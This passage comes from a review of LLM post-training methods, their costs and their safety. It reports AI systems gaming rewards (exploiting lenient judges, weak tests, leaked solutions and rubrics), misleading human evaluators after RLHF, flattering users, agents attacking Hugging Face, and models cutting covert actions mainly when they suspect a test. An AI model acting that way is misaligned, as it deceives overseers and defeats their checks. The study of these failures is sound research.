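Verifiable rewards avoid that problem only if the check is sound. A checker can accept a wrong answer, but rule-based checkers more often reject correct ones. They depend on hand-written rules about which expressions are equivalent, and as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains, they struggle with different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) found that ordinary words in an answer caused the most false rejections, and formatting and notation were also common causes.

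*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on 500 problems from MATH. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers, including a decimal equal to the fraction in the answer key, and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones have very different effects on training. If a checker rejects a fifth of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns nothing. Learning is slower, but training still favours correct answers. If a judge gives full marks to some kind of empty response, then on a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.3 on average and the empty response earns 1. Once the policy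 happens to produce such a response, training makes it more common.

Such responses exist. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect checkers, reports that trivial text raised the false acceptance rate to 80.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge, 66.8% for one of Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 models and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges were not reliably safer. One reward model built for mathematics erred the other way in a test, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. DeepSeek had found that a judge with a short reference answer resisted reward hacking in its own training, but these results suggest that other developers shouldn't assume their judges will too. Replacing a strict rule with a lenient judge may introduce errors that a policy can exploit, whereas the rule's errors only slow learning.

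### Weak unit tests

Code has the opposite problem from mathematics, because a test suite covers only some of the ways a program can be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts to fix software bugs, which other researchers had used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. That model learned by imitation, so the figure shows how weak the tests were before any policy had trained against them. Reinforcement learning would probably raise the figure, since it rewards any program that passes the tests.

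*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes passive mistakes of this kind from active exploitation, in which a coding agent uses leaked information about the solution to pass without solving the task. Better test coverage helps with passive mistakes but not with exploitation, which developers have to address by sealing off the environment.

Writing stricter tests is hard. When the audit used language models to write additional tests to block wrong solutions, 61.9% of the new tests also failed on the correct solution. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections, so the audit first ran every new test on the known correct solution.

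The damage may also extend beyond bad code. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else models learn from reward hacking. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites it among the evidence that policies can hack poorly safeguarded unit-test rewards. The audit of coding environments goes further, citing earlier research to claim that hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to wider misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour in other settings. If that is right, a weak test may affect how the model behaves on tasks that have no tests, as well as its coding score.

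### Rubrics as a middle course

Most requests have no answer key, but it is often possible to list what a good answer should contain. Researchers first used such lists, called rubrics, to evaluate free-form text. In 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and other projects began to use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each prompt has its own rubric, and a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion. Criteria for desirable properties have positive weights and those for undesirable ones have negative weights:

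reward = (weights of desirable properties present + sizes of weights of undesirable properties absent) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give advising emergency care a weight of 5, explaining the warning signs 3, and recommending a specific drug dose −2. A response that advises emergency care but omits both the warning signs and the dose scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, because leaving out the dose earns 2 points. GRPO can use this score like any other reward.

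People can read and dispute the criteria in a rubric, which they can't do with a reward model. But the reward still depends on a language model's verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much this matters in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training, graded the results by the same rubrics.

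For each stretch of 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit that the weak judge gave the policy was for things missing from its answers, according to the outside models. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Some of the early gains were real. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps, to a score of 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving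 at the end of its run, when it scored 0.316.

The weak and strong judges made similar kinds of errors. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted text that was on topic but did not make the required point. Each kind accounted for about a third of the errors, and the weak judge made roughly seven times as many errors as the strong judge.

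A better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong outside models preferred the trained policy when they graded responses by the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content and left out many ways in which an answer can be bad. Making more claims gives an answer more chances to meet a criterion, but also more chances to be wrong. The outside models can make mistakes, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with one another.

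Three proposed methods could reduce the gaming of rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors. But none of these methods can reward a quality that the rubric's writer has not thought of.

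### How to test a signal before relying on it

A low error rate on a fixed sample does not show that a signal is safe to optimise hard. The rule-based checker above accepted no wrong answers on 500 problems, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. R1-Zero's training run generated about 5.3 million responses, so at that rate some 32,000 wrong answers could have earned a reward. The rate would also rise during training, because rewarding wrong answers makes them more frequent.

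A more convincing test would train a policy against the signal for longer than the developer intends to, and track a second measure of quality that is not part of the reward. The second measure must not share the reward's flaws, as OpenAI's user trial did. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of outside models is a better design, and regular checks by people with time to verify the answers would be better still. If the reward and the independent measure kept rising together well past the planned stopping point, the developer would have good reason to trust the signal for a run of the planned length.

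The test should also be able to catch a known fault. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge a particular bias to see when the policy begins to exploit it and whether a monitoring system detects this. Coding tasks that no honest program can pass serve a similar purpose. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), some tests contradict the specification, and the instructions tell the model to stop if it finds one. A model that passes such a test anyway has pursued the reward against its instructions, which can be established without a judge.

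Independent checks throughout a run are expensive, so an early warning from the policy itself would be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. The difference shrank while the policy was actually learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the scores from the outside models peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

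Any such result holds only for policies about as capable as the one tested. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to fail for a model that could deliberately manipulate its reward, but thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do so. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each more capable policy, even if the reward has not changed.

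## Cost, data or goals: what drove each transition?

Few developers can afford to repeat such tests for every new policy, and most accounts of why training methods changed after InstructGPT mention cost. There are three competing explanations.

Cost is one explanation for these transitions. PPO uses four models and long runs, and nearly every later method removed a model or a stage. The papers on DPO, RLOO, GRPO and SimPO all mention simpler or cheaper training. If saving money was the main motive, total spending on post-training should have fallen, or at least grown slowly.

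Another explanation is that developers ran short of labels they could trust. People disagree on which response is better about a quarter of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices fails if a policy optimises it for long enough. On this view, written principles, GPT-4's ratings, thumbs-up buttons and answer keys look like successive attempts to find more reliable feedback.

Goals also changed. OpenAI's customers in 2022 mostly wanted writing, which only a reader can judge. By late 2024, leading companies were competing on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. If this shift in goals drove the change in rewards, developers should have kept preference training wherever they still wanted good conversation.

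The last explanation is that the companies with enough hardware for online training published less and less about it after 2022, so most papers from 2023 and 2024 describe what outsiders could run. On this view, the leading companies used reinforcement learning throughout, and only outsiders moved from PPO to DPO and then back to reinforcement learning when they could afford it.

### What each method holds in memory

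The table assumes that every model has 70 billion parameters. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter, while a model being trained needs about 16, because the usual optimiser also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages.

| Method | Models held | Models trained | Approximate memory | Generates responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 2 | 2,520 GB | Yes |
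| GRPO, learned reward | 3 | 1 | 1,400 GB | Yes |
| GRPO, rule as reward | 2 | 1 | 1,260 GB | Yes |
| DPO | 2 | 1 | 1,260 GB | No |
| SimPO | 1 | 1 | 1,120 GB | No |

These figures leave out the memory used to process and generate text, which can be large when responses are long. Without the KL penalty, which DAPO dropped, GRPO with a rule-based reward needs only one model.

Replacing PPO with DPO halves memory use, and removing only PPO's value model reduces it by 44%. Removing DPO's reference model saves 11%, close to the 10% measured in the SimPO paper. Saving memory is therefore a good reason to abandon PPO but a poor reason to prefer SimPO to DPO.

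By this count, GRPO with a rule-based reward needs the same memory as DPO, which helps explain how smaller groups could return to reinforcement learning. The memory saving doesn't explain why they wanted to, since they still had to generate responses during training, the slowest part of PPO.

### The price of labels and the people who made them

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting InstructGPT's data and running all the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they gave no dollar amount. Meta probably had a larger budget. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which would cost roughly $950,000 at the $0.67 per label that Google's researchers assumed. The true figure is likely higher because Meta's labelers compared responses within longer conversations.

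Most universities can't afford such sums, but large companies can. Labeling the 66,000 preference pairs used to train R1's helpfulness model would have cost about $44,000 at Google's rate for human labelers. DeepSeek could surely have paid that, so cost alone doesn't explain why it used its own model to label them.

Verifiable rewards did not end spending on human work either. For every task an agent learns, someone has to build an environment, such as a copy of a banking website with all the steps a customer might take (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). A product head at Scale AI, the data company that supplied some of InstructGPT's labelers, told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells this work, so it benefits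 if people believe demand is growing.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, expect the laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026, according to 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of one of the firm's discussions. They put the price of a single high-quality software engineering task at five figures. At $10,000, one task costs as much as 15,000 comparisons at Google's rate, although a policy can attempt the task many times. These are analysts' estimates, not company accounts. If they are even roughly right, the scarce item is now a realistic task with a check that a policy can't cheat, rather than a person's opinion of two answers.

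*TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts paid the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling text, while Sama's Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some of the text described sexual abuse and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for toxic content, so InstructGPT's contractors may have earned different amounts.

In August 2023, the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished. Replacing human preference labels with a model's judgements removes some of this work, but not all of the unpleasant tasks. Constitutional AI still needed crowdworkers to write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour.

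### Where the computing went

In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of processor time at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and the creation of fine-tuning data for $10,000.

The figure excludes the base model, whose final training run DeepSeek had estimated at about $5.6 million. Neither number includes salaries, hardware purchases, or failed experiments such as those with process reward models and tree search. The price DeepSeek charged for using R1 is also a poor guide to what the model cost to train. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* puts that price more than 90% below o1's per output token.

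A more useful comparison is with DeepSeek's earlier post-training of the same base model into the chat model DeepSeek-V3, which the company reported took 5,000 processor-hours. R1 took about 29 times as many. This contradicts the prediction that spending on post-training would fall, because developers ran far more updates even as each one became cheaper.

Developers had a financial reason to adopt the techniques behind reasoning models. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch, a research institute, estimates that the new techniques could then match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one with $200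 million and $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI also faced competition, particularly from Anthropic's coding models, and Epoch argues that adding post-training to a smaller model was the quickest way to respond. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. It adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google still gained a lot from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

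In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, presented at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) showed a chart of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. Lambert took the chart from OfficeChai, a website that credits SemiAnalysis.

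The chart starts at about 13 to 1 in favour of pretraining, compared with Epoch's 100 to 1. Epoch counts only a model's final training run, while the chart covers everything the companies' processors did. Other records support only part of the chart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users. Neither source separates post-training from the rest, so the claim that post-training takes more than half of all compute depends on one firm's estimate.

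A large increase is plausible, however, because the tasks have become much longer. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's measurements of a million attempts from one day of training. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction-following tasks and 93 minutes for software engineering tasks, in which the model took 249 turns.

### Who published and who could copy

OpenAI said that ChatGPT followed InstructGPT's procedure, but Chen, Jiao and colleagues complained in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) that most of the technical details were still unknown a year after ChatGPT's release. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI confirmed that it still used RLHF but withheld details of the training method and data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's continued use of RLHF, together with what researchers knew of Claude, supports the view that the leading companies never gave up reinforcement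 learning.

Developers outside the large labs worked with limited resources. Zephyr, a small model trained with DPO for a few hours, scored higher than Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on the MT-Bench conversation test. But in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it averaged 52% on a leaderboard of standard tests, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. DPO had improved Zephyr's conversational style, which GPT-4 rated highly as the judge.

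The divide between well-equipped companies and outsiders can't explain every change in method. Meta had the resources to use PPO and tried it, but still chose DPO for Llama 3. Well-equipped companies also supplied some of the methods outsiders adopted. Anthropic published its work on AI feedback, and DeepSeek developed GRPO.

R1 narrowed the gap with OpenAI for a time. SemiAnalysis calls it the first publicly released model to match OpenAI's reasoning behaviour, and DeepSeek published the training method with it. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing a small-scale version of this behaviour on a number puzzle for less than $30. This showed that the method was easy to try, although it did not show that $30 could produce a useful reasoning model.

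The gap is now widening again. Lambert warned at Cornell that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming as inaccessible as pretraining was in early 2023. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), he writes that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of frontier progress in 18 months. He runs a non-profit that does open post-training, so he has an interest in funders hearing this, but the compute figures also suggest that the gap is widening.

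Ideas also move into the companies more easily than out of them. A research paper can reach a frontier model in three to nine months, according to Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. Yet when Lambert started his book in 2024, he could find nothing online that explained how to do rejection sampling or train a model's character, though both were already in use.

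### Did answer checks replace preferences?

Released recipes are the best evidence of what drove each transition, because they show what developers did when they had to produce a complete assistant. Meta released the Llama 3 family in 2024, Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025. The Qwen3 row below describes the recipe for its largest models, and Olmo 3 Think is the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

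| Recipe | Main stages | Use of preferences | Use of answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Supervised, then PPO | Human rankings train the reward model | None |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds of supervised training and DPO | Human comparisons, for DPO and for a reward model | To filter training data |
| Tülu 3 | Supervised, DPO, RLVR | AI-labelled pairs for DPO | Reward in the last stage |
| R1 | Supervised, RL, supervised, RL | Reward models in the last 400 steps | Reward in both RL stages |
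| Qwen3 | Supervised, RL, supervised, RL | Reward model for tasks with no reference answer | Reward in both RL stages |
| Olmo 3 Think | Supervised, DPO, RL | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, and a judge for chat | Reward in the last stage |

Answer checks were an addition to preference training. Every assistant in the table that uses them for rewards also trains on preferences. R1-Zero, the only model trained without preferences, was a research model that wrote poorly. For reasoning tasks, however, answer checks replaced learned rewards. The balance also shifted toward answer checks. In Tülu 3, preference pairs far outnumbered prompts with checkable answers, while R1 used preference rewards for only a small part of its reinforcement learning.

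DPO removed the reward model from the loss, but developers still needed a way to select their data. For Llama 3, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best one for supervised training.

Lambert describes a further change in 2026. Developers fine-tune one model on general instructions, then train separate copies as specialists in fields such as coding or mathematics, instead of passing a single model through a series of stages. Each copy gets more supervised training and a lot of reinforcement learning. The developers then merge the specialists' skills into one final model.

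The merging method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The final model, called the student, writes a response to a prompt, and the specialist for that field acts as its teacher. For every token, the training signal is

log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the coding teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal is log 3, or about +1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the signal is about −2.3. Averaged over the student's responses, the signal is the negative KL divergence of the student from the teacher. RLHF used the same quantity to keep a policy near its starting point, while here it moves the student towards a better model.

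On-policy distillation gives the model a training signal for each token, so a 1,000-token response provides 1,000 signals, whereas an answer check provides one. This can greatly reduce the computation needed. In an experiment in Qwen3's technical report, both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 processor-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation from a larger teacher model took 1,800 and reached 74.4%. The experiment used only one teacher, and the hours exclude the teacher's training.

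Xiaomi was the first developer to document MOPD, in its MiMo-V2-Flash model. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten specialist models, and Kimi K3 combines nine. The recipes still differ. Nemotron combines its specialists in two rounds, while GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before this step. Cohere had earlier combined specialists more directly in its Command A model, by merging their weights.

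MOPD also lets a developer train each specialist with whatever reward suits its field, so the developer no longer has to balance answer checks and preferences within one run. Anthropic ran into a similar conflict in 2022, when training its assistant to be harmless made it less helpful.

### The reasons given and the evidence for them

| Change | Reason the developers gave | What the records support |
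|---|---|---|
| Imitation to RLHF | Quality that people recognise but no metric captures | Goals |
| Human labels to AI labels | Cheaper labels, and supervision that scales with the models | Scarce labels, especially outside large companies |
| PPO to DPO | Simpler and more stable training | Cost, and the divide between companies and outsiders |
| DPO to SimPO and ORPO | Less memory, and losses better matched to generation or supervised training | Little saving; cheap benchmarks made new losses easy to promote |
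| Value model to group averages | Memory, and value models that train poorly | Cost |
| Learned rewards to answer checks | Reward hacking in long runs, and reasoning not limited to human examples | Goals, and distrust of learned rewards |
| One model to merged specialists | Combining many skills | Goals, with distillation keeping the cost down |

The move to answer checks is the hardest transition to explain. Distrust of learned rewards can't explain the timing by itself, because Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimisation in 2022 and STaR had trained a model on checked answers earlier that year. Most of the ingredients were available more than two years before R1.

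Earlier attempts lacked a base model good enough to find correct solutions by itself, a factor that none of the four explanations includes. DeepSeek's early runs on small models had failed for this reason. Kantrowitz reports a similar view at Scale AI, that models had become capable enough to attempt the tasks. The change of goal led companies to pursue reasoning, which a simple reward could now produce because base models were stronger.

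The move from PPO to DPO also depended on cheap AI labels, which DPO's developers did not supply. Zephyr, for example, relied on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels came from GPT-4. Without such labels, a university that could afford to run DPO would still have had few preference pairs to train on. Cheaper training or more data alone would not have helped outsiders much.

### Is R1's training still alignment?

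Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment as acting in accordance with users' intentions, and judged it by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. R1's main reward covers a small part of that definition, since a correct answer to a mathematics problem is helpful. The reward does not measure whether the model should have helped, or whether its explanation reflects how it found the answer.

The terms changed along with the methods. Lambert recalls that "post-training" first became prominent with the release of GPT-4, when OpenAI described a "post-training alignment process". DeepSeek used the same kind of reinforcement learning algorithm in R1 mostly to improve capability. R1's long reinforcement learning stage is therefore more accurately called capability training, and "alignment" is better reserved for the later work on helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek measured a high rate of unsafe responses,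 which shows that successful capability training does not by itself align a model.

Training a model on preferences does not necessarily align it. The InstructGPT paper warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which the platform's users might not want. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 came from a reward that included users' reactions.

Some of the safety work has also moved from the reward to monitoring models as they run. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models' reasoning added an overhead of about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, according to Lambert's slides. This overhead continues for as long as the models are monitored, and is in addition to any safety training.

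### The dispute over RLHF's effect on safety

RLHF began as alignment research but was later used to make models more capable, which raises the question of whether safety researchers should have developed it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments and worked on InstructGPT, defended the decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not make progress on harder alignment problems until they had put simple solutions into practice. Plans in which AI systems help people judge difficult work also need a way to train models on those judgements. He accepted that RLHF made models more useful, but thought companies would soon have developed it anyway. Holding it back might have hidden what models could do and led to a more sudden change later.

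Christiano's critics doubted that the acceleration was small. In the comments on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF had helped turn language models into commercial products and so brought in investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues.

InstructGPT's results partly support both sides. Labelers clearly preferred it to the supervised model, but the supervised model was already a great improvement on GPT-3. Later events support the critics on one point. Interconnects describes the core of modern post-training as "born in the alignment field", and GRPO descends directly from the PPO that OpenAI applied to human preferences. Christiano's claim that others would soon have built RLHF is harder to test. STaR appeared in the same month as the InstructGPT paper and used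 no human preferences, which suggests that reasoning models did not depend on RLHF.

Another criticism is that RLHF may hide the problems it was meant to solve. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that some of its faults can't be fixed within the method, because people can't reliably judge work too difficult for them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave evaluators only a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

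Ouyang and colleagues chose to improve existing systems and learn from the results, and conceded that this approach does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. Christiano's defence depends on researchers going on to work on those problems. RLHF was a reasonable first step if it led to better supervision, but companies that treated pleasant behaviour as proof of safety would make it harmful.

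### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI has since used the training methods of reasoning models to teach models its safety rules. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained o1 and related models to recall the text of its safety policies and reason about them before answering.

1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
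2. A judge model, which also has the policy, discards poor examples.
3. The researchers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge model scoring the answers against the policy.

In OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, no person labels the responses, and the model learns to use written rules in its reasoning. Constitutional AI also relied on written principles, but its final model never had to cite them. OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning, because rewarding it directly might teach the model to write reassuring thoughts that did not match its behaviour.

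According to the paper, o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Earlier safety training had usually improved one at the expense of the other. This is good evidence that reasoning training can improve alignment as well as capability. However, the reward still comes from a model's judgement, so it has the same weaknesses as other model judges.

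In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research took on a harder case by training o3 and o4-mini on rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information from users. In tests designed to elicit covert actions, o3's rate fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.
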